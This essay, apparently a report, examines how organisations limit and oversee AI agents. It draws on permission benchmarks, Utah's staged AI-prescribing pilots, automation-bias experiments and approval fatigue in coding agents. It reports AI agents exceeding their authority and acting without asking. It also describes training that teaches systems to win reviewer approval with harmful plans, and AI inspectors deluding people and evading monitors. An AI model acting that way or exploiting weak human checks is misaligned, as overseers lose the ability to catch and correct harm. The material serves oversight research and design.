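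Three computer science students labelled the scenarios independently, and Pochampally compared the models' choices with the majority label. Where most of the students would not have acted, the models acted between 20.2% (Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite) and 58.8% (GPT-OSS-20B) of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 acted in 40.3% of these cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 54.8%. The models also made the opposite mistake, holding back in 19.4% to 29.0% of the cases where most of the students would have acted. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did this most often, so its low rate of acting wrongly came partly from being more cautious in general. Its rate of acting did not change in any of the twelve pairs that varied the stakes.

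All the models were much less likely to take an action that the user hadn't asked for. Irreversibility had widely varying effects, lowering the rate of acting by 17 percentage points in one model and by 63 in another.

In a follow-up, Pochampally gave the models 48 of the scenarios as tasks with simulated tools. They could always ask the user a question, but every model did so even less often than when it was only judging a proposed action. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. The cause is unclear, because the two versions of the test differed in several ways. Even so, an organisation shouldn't assume that a model that gives cautious answers about permission will be as cautious when it does the work itself.

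The precise percentages deserve less weight because the students often disagreed with each other, the scenarios were artificial, and developers have since released newer models. AuthorizationBench, a related benchmark that Pochampally describes, is closer to real use. Its 286 tasks are based on 44 real cases of agents exceeding their authority. Agents exceeded their authority in 10.5% to 26.6% of runs, and did so less often if they asked the user first.

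Clear rules made a large difference. When a written policy determined the right answer, the three models Pochampally tested chose correctly at least 97% of the time and erred only by asking unnecessary questions. These tests were fairly easy, but they suggest that the hospital should state its spending limits explicitly instead of telling the agent to use good judgement.

The follow-up also showed that a person who can only approve or reject can't properly answer many of the questions agents ask. Whenever an agent ended a task with a question, Pochampally replied "Yes, go ahead with that action." This worked for 117 of the 120 questions that only asked for permission. Another 107 questions, nearly half the total, offered an alternative, asked about timing or requested further information, and a plain yes often failed to settle them.

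### A limit designed to loosen

Organisations can also start with a strict limit and relax it as they gain experience. Utah has allowed the company Nolla Health to do this with acne prescriptions since October 2026. Patients scan their faces with an app and enter their medical history, and the AI system chooses a treatment and sends the prescription to a pharmacy. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026), the state waived its requirement for a licensed prescriber. Each prescription still carries a clinician's name although no person writes it, so this is a clear case of delegation behind a human signature.

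A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. For the next 400 patients, the system issues prescriptions alone and a physician reviews them afterwards. From then on, a physician checks only a sample. HealthDay reports weekly reviews in the second stage and then a monthly check of at least 10% of prescriptions, but KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions* describes daily reviews followed by a weekly sample. The difference affects how long a patient might use the wrong cream before anybody notices. With a 10% sample, nine out of ten bad prescriptions would never be reviewed.

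The system therefore moves from needing approval to only being audited, but its caps stay in place, which makes the later, looser stages defensible. It can prescribe only eight medicines, all applied to the skin, and it refers patients to a physician when its confidence is too low. Their most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling.

Early reviews provide little evidence about rare errors. A system that made a bad choice for 3% of patients would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of getting through the first 100 without a mistake. After 500 patients without a mistake, the error rate could still plausibly be 0.6%. That may be acceptable for prescribing acne cream. For a decision where an error rate of one in 10,000 would be disastrous, people would have to check about 30,000 cases without finding an error to be similarly confident that the rate was lower. Even then, the result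 would apply only as long as new cases resembled the old ones.

Other pilots in Utah loosen the limit only if results are good enough. Legion, whose system renews existing prescriptions, must show that physicians agree with it in more than 98% of the first 250 cases and then in more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. That allows at most four disagreements in the first stage and nine in the second. For another company, Doctronic, the state requires consistent safety in each phase before the next begins, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026). Relying on results is better than counting patients, although agreement with physicians is a proxy for patients' health.

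If officials can loosen a limit, they should also be able to tighten it. Bara (2026), in *HAIF*, proposes levels of autonomy for AI systems in the workplace, with criteria for both promoting and demoting a system. Bara also notes that as AI improves, the effort of overseeing it becomes harder to justify, even though more depends on that oversight. Utah's Nolla pilot runs for one year and the state may renew it for two more, so officials will have to decide whether to continue it. They can also change a pilot in response to criticism. After the state's medical licensing board objected that nobody had consulted it about the Doctronic pilot, the state kept the programme but removed two drugs.

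### Limits inside the system

Payment software can enforce a spending cap whatever the agent is trying to achieve. Two other proposals would build the limit into the AI system's own behaviour.

Under supervised delegation, developers would train AI systems to have no lasting goals beyond the tasks people give them. Such a system could still interpret instructions sensibly and make its own decisions within a task, but it would not act outside the task, even to benefit the user. If the hospital's agent were asked to buy gloves, it wouldn't also renegotiate the cleaning contract to save money, and it wouldn't try to stop the manager from making a bad purchase.

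Users would report whenever a system went beyond its instructions, and developers would penalise that behaviour in training, even if the result was good. It is much easier to notice that a system has done something nobody requested than to work out the long-term effects of its actions. But a system trained this way might still learn the wrong goal. For instance, if it can complete tasks only while it is running, it may come to value staying in operation for its own sake. More capable systems may also learn to hide behaviour that their supervisors would penalise.

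The AI researcher John Schulman made a narrower proposal in the talk *Keeping Humans in the Loop*. An AI system would ask for human approval before any consequential action, such as making a large transaction or firing someone. The system itself would enforce this rule, which Schulman calls a "leash". The person would have to understand the reasons for the action, its benefits and its drawbacks, rather than just click a button. The system might need to teach the person the relevant background and then quiz them.

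Schulman thinks developers could start on this now because it would already be useful. For example, an assistant that asks before spending money or handing over a password offers some protection against phishing. Schulman also called the idea deeply flawed, partly because companies would want to remove the limit, which slows everything down. Schulman worried most that regulators might come under pressure to restrict AI in every occupation, much as a union's lobbying has kept conductors on New York's subway trains.

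Another weakness of both proposals is that training produces the limit as well as the goal, so a flaw that makes the goal wrong could also affect the limit. DelegationBench gives some reason for concern, since the models asked for permission less often when they were doing the work. A trained habit of asking is useful in situations that no written rule covers, but adding an external lock would be safer for the most serious decisions.

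### How influence gets round a limit

A system can obey every rule and still shape decisions that people have reserved for themselves, even if neither the system nor anyone else intends this.

One way to bypass a limit is through advice. Suppose the purchasing director makes every large purchase personally, but the agent draws up the shortlist. The agent ranks suppliers by price and lists three, so the director, who is free to choose any supplier, never hears of the firm with the strongest gloves. The same could happen in government. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a future in which politicians officially make the laws but rely on AI systems to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is.

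Requiring approval doesn't stop a system from screening out options, because the person sees only the one it chose. A spending cap doesn't stop it either. Keeping the system out of the decision entirely does, but people then lose its help. To keep more of that help, people can search for options themselves before they see the system's list. Auditors can also look for the problem if they examine the options the system rejected. Schulman's quiz would not be enough, because the system that proposes the action would also choose what to teach.

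Influence can also build up through many small decisions. The hospital's agent is not allowed to spend more than $5,000 on an order, but it orders whenever stocks run low. Over a year it might place 50 orders of $3,000 with the same supplier. The hospital would then depend on a supplier with which it had spent $150,000, although no one had decided to rely on that supplier. Each order would be within the limit, and a manager who approved them one at a time might not notice anything unusual.

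Armesto and Kolb address this with a separate test for the whole sequence of actions. A sequence is in the envelope only if every step is allowed and the steps are acceptable together, given their order, their combined risk and who carries them out. For example, an organisation may let an employee draft payments and approve payments, but not do both for the same payment. For the hospital, the simplest remedy is a yearly cap on total spending with each supplier. An audit of the yearly totals would also reveal the pattern, but only after the hospital had come to depend on the supplier.

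Agents can also pass work to other agents. The purchasing agent might ask a logistics agent to arrange deliveries, and the logistics agent might have permission to sign long-term transport contracts. The hospital never gave the purchasing agent that power, but its request could still lead to a contract. In the discharge system that Arora and colleagues describe, one agent coordinates three others, which handle medication, insurance and scheduling, and patient instructions. If their results conflict, the coordinating agent must refer the matter to a clinician. The agents may not contact each other about matters outside their tasks, and the rules prohibit certain combinations of tools even when each tool is allowed on its own. A person or a fixed software check must confirm any step that changes something in the outside world before the agents take it.

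Caps that apply to the whole chain of agents stop an agent from gaining extra powers by handing work to another. Requiring approval at the final step, when someone is about to sign the contract, also blocks this route, but approving only the original request would miss it. A veto would also miss it if it covered only the original request, and may come too late if the agents finish their work within seconds.

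Influence is hardest to block when it comes from whole areas of society that people have delegated to AI. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, the state and culture affect one another, and that these connections can spread a loss of human influence as easily as prevent it. The tobacco industry, for instance, used its money for decades to influence government policy and public attitudes. Companies run largely by AI systems could do the same, even in a country where only people may vote, pass laws or hold office.

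Taxes provide another example. Governments that depend on taxes from working citizens have a reason to keep those citizens productive and cooperative. If AI systems did most of the work, governments would get their revenue from AI companies instead. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue, which tend to depend less on their citizens and respond less to them. Parliament might still set every tax rate, but it would have less reason to listen to voters and more reason to listen to the companies.

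Efforts to fix one area can put more strain on another. If people lose their wages to automation, the state can support them with payments. They would then depend on the state for their income at the same time as the state stopped depending on them for taxes. This can happen without anyone planning it, because companies want profits, states want to keep up with their rivals, and individuals want useful products.

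The argument rests on historical comparisons, and its strongest version depends on AI replacing most human work. If people continue to earn most of the income, governments will continue to need them. But if AI does replace most human work, rules that reserve individual decisions for humans can't solve the problem. An approval requirement for new laws doesn't affect who pays for lobbying, and an audit of one company won't detect a shift across the economy. Keeping AI systems out of government would stop them from drafting laws but leave their economic influence intact.

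A limit would have to apply to the delegated area itself, for example by capping the share of investment that AI systems control, and someone would have to monitor the overall balance. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of new laws as a sign of whether people can still understand them. They say nobody yet has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

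## Why human approval becomes a formality

Requiring a manager's approval protects a hospital from bad purchases only if the manager would sometimes say no. Rubber-stamping is approval without a check that could have changed the outcome. A manager who signs 300 orders a day without reading them is rubber-stamping, and so is one who reads every order but knows too little about gloves to question any of them. In both cases the hospital has delegated a decision it meant to reserve. A system trained to win approval may also mislead reviewers who look carefully, but inattention alone is enough to defeat a limit on delegation.

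Rubber-stamping can look like laziness. Economists have shown that a conscientious person may have good reasons for it.

### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. For example, shareholders have formal authority over a company's board, but top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often approve whatever their divisions propose.

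In Aghion and Tirole's model, a boss and a subordinate choose among projects that look identical until someone investigates. Some projects would be disastrous, so nobody wants to pick one blindly. Each person can put effort into investigating, which reveals either the value of every project or nothing. If the boss learns the values, the boss picks the best project and ignores the subordinate. If only the subordinate learns them, the subordinate recommends a personal favourite, and the boss accepts it because it is better than guessing or doing nothing.

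Suppose the boss has the right to make every decision but learns enough to choose a project only 20% of the time, while the subordinate does so 90% of the time. The boss then really decides in 20% of cases and the subordinate in 72% (0.8 × 0.9). In the other 8%, neither knows enough to start a project.

A boss with too many responsibilities or too little time investigates less, and so loses real authority while keeping formal authority. Aghion and Tirole give the example of outside members of a thesis jury, who usually have to accept the thesis if they get involved only when it arrives. In their model, loose supervision also makes subordinates work harder, because they expect the boss to overrule them less often. An AI system doesn't need that encouragement, so an organisation that supervises one loosely gives up control and gets less in return.

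Rubber-stamping makes sense in this model because the subordinate's favourite project always benefits the boss to some extent, and the boss knows roughly how much. Nobody can be sure of this with a system trained on a proxy. On the content platform described earlier, the system's changes helped users until the spare resources ran out, then harmed them. A reviewer who learned to trust the system while its changes helped users would have no obvious reason to stop trusting it when they became harmful.

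*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts the model to an organisation that can give the final say to an employee or to an AI system. The AI system learns the value of the projects with probability E, at no extra cost, while the employee has to work to learn it. An employee with the final say keeps working until the marginal cost of effort equals (1 − Eβ)b, where b is what the employee gains from a favourite project and β is the fraction of that gain the employee would still get from the AI system's choice. As the system improves, E rises and the employee has less reason to make an effort.

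Suppose b is 1, β is 0.8, and the cost of effort is half the square of the employee's chance of success. If the system finds the answer half the time, the employee works hard enough to succeed 60% of the time. If the system finds it 90% of the time, the employee's success rate drops to 28%, and it would drop to 10% if the system had the final say. Reserving the decision for the employee therefore preserves some effort, but the employee still works much less hard than with the worse system. Athey and colleagues call this the temptation to "fall asleep at the wheel".

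They conclude that an organisation may do better with a less reliable AI system than the best one available, or even with one biased against its employees' interests, because employees would then work harder. This only helps if employees know about the flaw, since they will trust a system with a hidden fault in its objective as much as a good one.

### When checking stops paying

Simple arithmetic shows the same problem. Suppose each check is a loss of 5 to the reviewer, each approved mistake is a loss of 100, and checking catches 80% of mistakes. If the AI system is wrong 10% of the time, approving everything leads to an average loss of 10 per decision. Checking everything lowers that to 7, with 5 from the check and 2 from missed mistakes, so the reviewer checks.

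Now suppose developers halve the error rate to 5%. Approving everything costs 5, while checking costs 6. A reviewer who wants to keep costs down stops checking, and the expected loss from undetected mistakes rises from 2 to 5, although the system makes half as many mistakes.

| System's error rate | Cost of approving unread | Cost of checking | Cheaper choice | Loss that gets through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
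| 20% | 20 | 9 | Check | 4 |
| 10% | 10 | 7 | Check | 2 |
| 7% | 7 | 6.4 | Check | 1.4 |
| 5% | 5 | 6 | Approve unread | 5 |
| 2% | 2 | 5.4 | Approve unread | 2 |
| 1% | 1 | 5.2 | Approve unread | 1 |

The reviewer stops checking when the system's error rate falls below 6.25%, which is the cost of a check divided by the loss it would prevent if the system were certainly wrong (5 ÷ 80). The expected loss that gets through is 1.25 just above that rate and five times as much just below it, because the reviewer now approves decisions without checking them. The error rate has to fall below 2% before less harm gets through than at 10%, where the reviewer still checks.

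The total cost still falls from 7 to 5, so if these figures are right, the organisation is better off when its reviewer stops checking. The danger is that the figures are often wrong, or right only for the reviewer.

For instance, a mistake might cause a loss of 40 to the reviewer's employer and 60 to outsiders. An employer that counts only its own losses would stop checking once the error rate fell below about 15.6%. At an error rate of 10%, it would approve everything unread, and the average total loss per decision would be 10, instead of 7 with checking.

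The organisation may also fail to measure most of the harm. If a mistake costs 300 but only 100 of that appears in the accounts, checking is worthwhile at an error rate of 5%, since it would cost 8 and approving everything would cost 15. The reviewer would still stop checking, because approving everything would appear to cost only 5. Harm is likely to go unmeasured in this way when the AI system has the wrong objective, because an organisation that judges the system by a proxy will probably judge its mistakes by the same proxy.

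The argument so far has assumed that the reviewer checks either fully or not at all. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) lets the reviewer choose how long to look. A reviewer who knows the true error rate then spends less time on a better system, and the share of work that goes out with a mistake stays constant until checking is no longer worth the time. In Lijo's example, a mistake takes five minutes on average to find, ten minutes to repair, and ten hours to fix if nobody catches it, which makes the constant share about 0.85%. Improving the system saves time but doesn't make the results safer until its error rate falls below 0.85% and the reviewer stops checking. A better system therefore leads to more harm only if checking is close to all-or-nothing.

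Misplaced trust does damage in both versions. In Lijo's model, a reviewer who overestimates the system's reliability tenfold lets through ten times as many mistakes, as long as the true error rate is high enough that the reviewer still does some checking.

### How reviewers behave in experiments

Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested whether people make less effort when the AI is better. In the experiment, 181 professional recruiters each reviewed 44 résumés for a software engineering job. Some worked without AI, and the rest received recommendations from a system they knew to be perfect, good or less good. They had to judge candidates only on mathematical ability, for which Dell'Acqua had test results, so every decision had a right answer. Recruiters with better AI were less accurate than those with worse AI, spent less time on each résumé, and were more likely to pick the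 recommended candidate automatically. The effect came mainly from experienced recruiters, so experience alone does not prevent it.

Lijo reanalyses a study of management consultants that found a similar pattern on a task its researchers chose because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI got the right answer 84.5% of the time and took about 38 minutes. Those with GPT-4 were right 70.6% of the time and took 31 minutes, while those who also received an overview of how to prompt it were right 60.0% of the time and took 26 minutes. Misplaced trust could explain this, but Lijo points out that consultants with little at stake in an experiment might not have checked much anyway.

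Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite evidence against it. One possible cause is that disagreeing takes more work than agreeing. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 2,784 online workers, who checked greenhouse gas figures from company reports. Each worker saw ten tables, each with a figure that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves and made some of them wrong. Half of the workers only had to mark each figure as right or wrong, while the others also had to correct any figure they marked as wrong.

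The extra work made people reject fewer figures, including fewer of the wrong ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites this as evidence of automation bias. But people also rejected fewer correct figures, and overall accuracy was slightly higher with the extra work (68% compared with 66%). Beck and colleagues found no change in accuracy after adjusting for differences between the workers. The experiment shows that effort affects how often people disagree with a machine, but it doesn't show that a little extra effort makes review worse.

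About 1,200 of the workers had answered questions about their attitudes to AI a week earlier, and the more sceptical ones caught more errors and were more accurate. Workers spotted 82% of spelling mistakes, such as two swapped digits, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for what counted as a company's emissions. An AI system with the wrong objective is more likely to make the second kind of mistake, since its figures can be accurate while its choice of what to count is wrong.

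People with relevant training may do better. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer.

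Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias in the easier rounds, in which people could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice. Across all these trials, including those with correct advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. For trials with wrong advice, Kahn and colleagues estimate that cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as skill at the task. Both groups failed to follow correct advice about equally often (44.4% and 45.1% of trials), though this measure counts anyone who kept their first answer for any reason.

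Training may explain the cadets' advantage, but the comparison can't prove it because the public took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI tools were much more familiar. The session was also short, with a median of 12 minutes, so it is weak evidence of how people would judge the 200th aircraft of a long night. It also didn't test whether people notice a problem when the system raises no alarm, which matters for a veto because the action goes ahead if nobody objects.

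Specialists who form their own opinion first resist most bad advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples and then saw an AI system's estimate. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, a wrong AI estimate led them to abandon a correct judgement about whether the share exceeded 25%. In another 29, they corrected a mistake of their own. They didn't follow bad advice more often under time pressure, but when they did follow it, their errors were larger than without time pressure.

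Studies of online workers may exaggerate automation bias. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that many of the studies reporting this bias had paid online workers to do tasks they knew little about, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies that gave experts realistic work found much weaker bias or none. Dell'Acqua's recruiters are a counterexample, since they were professionals with an incentive to choose well.

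Reviewers also need to know how often the system is wrong. Lijo tested this in October 2026 with AI models as reviewers instead of people. A Claude model checked short financial briefs with nine figures each, and could look up any figure in the original company accounts. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as 3 minutes lost and an undetected error as 10 hours lost. In the main test, 30% of the briefs contained a wrong figure. When Lijo gave the model the true error rate, it checked at least part of every brief and no errors got through. When Lijo told it the rate was 3%, it looked nothing up in 29 of 40 briefs, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure.

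The model acted sensibly given its instructions. At an error rate of 3%, skipping all checks loses 18 minutes on average, while a full check takes 27. At 30%, skipping them loses 180. The test therefore shows how a false reliability figure can mislead a reviewer that reasons correctly, but not how a person would react. The West Point cadets did respond to similar claims, changing their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers told them that the source of the advice had been extensively tested. Whoever supplies the reliability figure has some control over how much checking takes place.

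### Reviewers at work

Experiments can't show how people behave after months in the same job. Workplace evidence is more limited and some of it is old, but it includes a case of the failure that delegation limits are meant to contain.

In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues published *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*, a study of software that American hospitals used to find patients who needed extra care. The software predicted each patient's medical costs as a proxy for medical need. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the software underestimated how much care Black patients needed. Correcting this would have raised the proportion of automatically selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

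Doctors could have fixed the problem, because they helped decide which patients joined the programme. They corrected only a small part of the bias, far less than a model predicting health instead of cost would have. They may have missed the rest because a doctor sees one patient at a time, and each score can look reasonable on its own. The researchers found the pattern by comparing scores with health records for thousands of patients.

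Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who answer calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide whether to investigate, did better. In August 2016 the county gave them software that scores each case from 1 to 20 by the risk to the children. Officials later discovered that a technical fault had produced some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that the workers followed the software less often when its score was wrong, even for the highest-risk cases, which they could close without an investigation only if a supervisor agreed.

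This is good evidence that people can catch a machine's errors in real work, though the conditions were favourable. The workers had heard the call and could look up the family's records themselves, and the county treated the score as one factor among several. The software was also a fairly simple statistical model, and most of its wrong scores were close to the right ones.

Doctors at the American health insurer Cigna signed claim denials in batches, according to ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023). Software first flagged claims in which the treatment didn't match a list of approved diagnoses. Over two months in 2022, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The reviews took about 100 hours in total; at five minutes per claim, they would have taken 25,000. Cigna disputed the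 account and said the system sped up payment for routine, low-cost tests.

If ProPublica's figures are right, even a conscientious doctor could not have made a medical judgement in the time available. Like the employer that counts only its own losses, Cigna also had little to gain from a careful check, because a wrong denial saved it money and left the patient with the bill.

The most recent evidence comes from software development. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users by default before running commands or changing files. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes such behaviour to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

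A high approval rate doesn't prove that users approve commands without checking them. If 97% of the commands were harmless, a user who checked every one carefully would approve 97% of them. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before starting work. This suggests that they read plans more carefully than commands, but they may also find more to disagree with in a plan.

Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers in which one approval request per session was changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Refusals fell as testers got tired or bored, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers had none of their own work at risk, so real users may be more careful. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was replacing the requests with an automated check. Still, real users start a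 quarter of interactive sessions with all approval requests switched off.

### Can a weak reviewer be worse than none?

Ben Green argues that requiring human oversight can be harmful as well as ineffective. Green's 2022 paper, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveys 41 policies and concludes that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. The requirement then gives officials a reason to adopt flawed or controversial systems they might otherwise have rejected, because a person is supposedly there to catch mistakes. When something goes wrong, the agency and the software company can blame the employee who signed off on the decision.

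Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm for a decision at all before adopting one, and to provide evidence that people can oversee it as proposed. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan. This is stricter than most oversight rules, including the EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

Whether Green is right about a particular case depends on what the organisation would have done without a reviewer. A reviewer who catches 14% of dangerous actions prevents some harm if the organisation would have used the system anyway. But if it would have kept the decision with people had there been no reviewer, the 86% that the reviewer misses are a result of the oversight requirement.

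The Allegheny study is the best evidence against the general claim that people can't oversee algorithms. But it also supports Green's proposal, because it shows that an agency can find out whether its staff catch errors. Allegheny found out by accident, after the software had been in use for some time, but other agencies could test their staff before giving a system any power over real cases.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) lists four conditions that such a test could cover. Effective reviewers need the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own behaviour (which fatigue can undermine), and the motivation to do the job properly. The Allegheny workers appear to have met all four. Cigna's doctors had the formal power to approve a claim but no time to learn anything about it, yet they would still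 have satisfied a rule that required only a doctor's signature.

### What might keep reviewers attentive

One remedy is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the recommendation, so that they have something to compare it with and can't simply agree. Kahn and colleagues cite a research review that found the most effective designs make people think critically about a system's output and verify it independently. In the West Point and pathology experiments, participants answered before seeing the advice, and most resisted bad advice. Neither experiment included a comparison group that saw the advice first, so they don't show how much answering first helped. This remedy also takes up reviewers' time. A hospital manager who must choose the gloves before seeing the agent's choice, for example, does most of the work the agent was supposed to save.

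Organisations can also plant errors to see whether reviewers catch them, as airports do by inserting images of fake weapons into baggage scans. Anthropic's experiment shows that planted errors are a good way to measure attention. Looking only at the approval rate would have revealed much less. It is less clear that planted errors make people more attentive. Beck and colleagues showed half of their workers three wrong figures at the start, and these workers were no better at catching later errors than those who started with three correct ones. But nobody told the workers that they had seen errors, so planted errors with feedback and penalties might work better.

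In the earlier calculation, the reviewer stops checking at an error rate of 5%. Penalties could change that. If the organisation plants errors in another 5% of cases and penalises a missed one as heavily as a real mistake, the reviewer faces an effective error rate of 10% and starts checking again. The loss from real mistakes drops from 5 to 1, but each check costs 5, so the total rises from 5 to 6. The scheme would be worthwhile only if the organisation believed that a real mistake costs more than 125. Planted errors must also resemble the dangerous ones. Reviewers who practise on swapped digits may get better at spotting them and still miss a purchasing policy that ignores quality.

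Limiting the workload has more direct support, because Anthropic's testers were over three times as likely to catch a dangerous command early in a session as after 50 requests. Even at the start, they missed about five out of six dangerous commands. In workshops that Faas and colleagues ran, experts in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. Participants preferred to concentrate on borderline cases or the system's known weaknesses. The hospital could similarly set its spending limits so that only about ten orders a day reached the manager. The manager could then concentrate on the most important decisions, provided that someone had worked out which orders those were.

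Audits usually look at cases where the reviewer and the system disagreed, because someone has already noticed a problem there. If reviewers are rubber-stamping, the mistakes are among the cases where they agreed with the system. An auditor can take a random sample of those cases and judge each one without seeing the system's answer or the reviewer's. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias in the hospital software in a similar way, by comparing its output with independent records.

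Such audits can also show when it is safe to stop checking, by the same reasoning as for Utah's prescriptions. With the earlier example's threshold of 6.25%, 47 clean cases are enough for 95% confidence that the error rate is below the threshold. Lijo's threshold of 0.85% requires 352. None of the studies described here tested whether auditing agreements makes reviewers more careful, but there is some reason to expect it, since De-Arteaga and colleagues mention earlier research in which people showed less automation bias when they had to answer for their decisions.

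Simpler measures have done badly. Beck and colleagues offered half of their workers a bonus for finishing among the most accurate 10%. It made no meaningful difference, but the bonus was small (£0.75) and the workers may already have been trying their best. In Lijo's test, an instruction to treat claims about past reliability as unverified also failed. In 26 of 40 briefs, the AI reviewer described the 3% figure as unverified but still checked nothing.

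Hiring sceptical reviewers might help, since sceptics caught more errors in Beck and colleagues' experiment, but they also rejected more correct figures. In some jobs, rejecting a correct answer would be just as dangerous as missing an error. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after the crew rejected the combat system's correct identification of the aircraft as civilian.

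Reducing the cost of a check avoids some of these trade-offs. If a check costs 2 instead of 5, it is worthwhile at any error rate above 2.5%. At an error rate of 5%, the reviewer then checks, which reduces the loss from undetected errors from 5 to 1 and the total cost from 5 to 3. The purchasing agent could show the results of independent strength tests next to each order. As with Schulman's quiz, this information would have to come from somewhere other than the agent. Lijo's model also predicts that easier checking reduces both undetected errors and total costs, but the experiment did not test this prediction.

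Anthropic's solution was to replace most human checks with an automated one that blocks risky commands and allows the rest. In the experiment, it stopped 89% of the dangerous commands, compared with 13.6% for the testers, and it did not get worse in long sessions. This is a large improvement for recognisably dangerous commands, but it delegates a decision that used to belong to the user, and the check will miss any harm that its designers didn't train it to recognise. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested the check with synthetic attacks designed to get past it. It missed 12% at first, and 7% after Anthropic improved it. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to the systems that run a live service.

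## What happens when a system is trained to win the reviewer's approval

A reviewer who pays full attention can still approve a harmful plan. Suppose the hospital's manager now reads every glove order carefully, and the developers of the purchasing agent train it on the manager's verdicts, counting each approval as a success and each rejection as a failure. Approval is then the proxy, and anything the manager cannot see or does not think about is an unmentioned attribute. When the manager later decides whether to veto an order, that decision is the same test the agent was trained to pass.

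### How training can use up a veto

Developers train many language models in roughly this way, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and developers adjust the first model so that its answers get high predicted ratings. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between what people really want, what raters approve in limited time, and what the second model predicts. Developers usually have to train on the predictions, because expert judgement without a time limit is too expensive.

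Suppose that 20 of every 100 orders an agent proposes are harmful, and that the manager rejects 16 of those and approves everything else. Of the 84 approved orders, 4 are harmful. Training then teaches the agent to stop proposing the kinds of order the manager rejects. If nothing else changes, the manager now approves every order, and nearly 5% of approved orders are harmful (4 in 84), as before. The agent wastes less of the manager's time, but the veto no longer stops any harmful orders.

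The result is worse if the harmful orders the manager misses also look better than honest ones. Gloves that tear easily are often cheaper, so an order for them can look like a bargain. Training would make such orders more common. If they rose to 20 in every 100, the manager would approve all 20, compared with only 4 of 20 harmful orders before training.

This can happen without the agent intending to deceive anyone, because training reinforces whatever people approve. But the manager's blind spots must be consistent enough to affect what the agent learns, and the person with the veto must share the blind spots of the people whose ratings trained it. A surgeon who has had gloves tear during an operation, for example, might reject orders that a purchasing manager would approve.

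### Why rival inspectors might not expose the harm

People could have other AI systems look for harmful plans and report them. A reader of Christiano's 2021 story asked why nobody in it manages to do this. Seizing the world's cameras without leaving a trace would take a lot of preparation, and an AI inspector could earn a large reward by exposing it.

Christiano replied that if inspectors could make the danger clear to people, there would be little need to set AI systems against each other, because developers would train some of them to explain risks. The failure can therefore happen only with plans that do not look clearly bad to people even after they have heard every possible objection. As examples, he suggested plans involving tiny machines that behave in complicated ways, networks of computer systems that nobody can understand, and new AI systems that people can judge only from predictions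 of their behaviour. Experiments might in principle settle whether such a plan is dangerous, but be far too expensive without insights that only the machines have.

The inspectors could help deceive people without conspiring with the systems they inspect. Christiano imagined the AI systems in the story competing constantly, as the marketing systems of two burger chains would. But many of them would do well by their own objectives if people were deluded, so they would tend to delude them, with or without explicit coordination.

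Training also shapes automated watchdogs, the systems that warn people about dangers. If people reward the warnings they find convincing, a watchdog can get as much reward for inventing a danger as for reporting a real one. In *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, the watchdogs at first explain real dangers, and people act on their warnings. Eventually people cannot tell real warnings from bogus ones and become numb to both.

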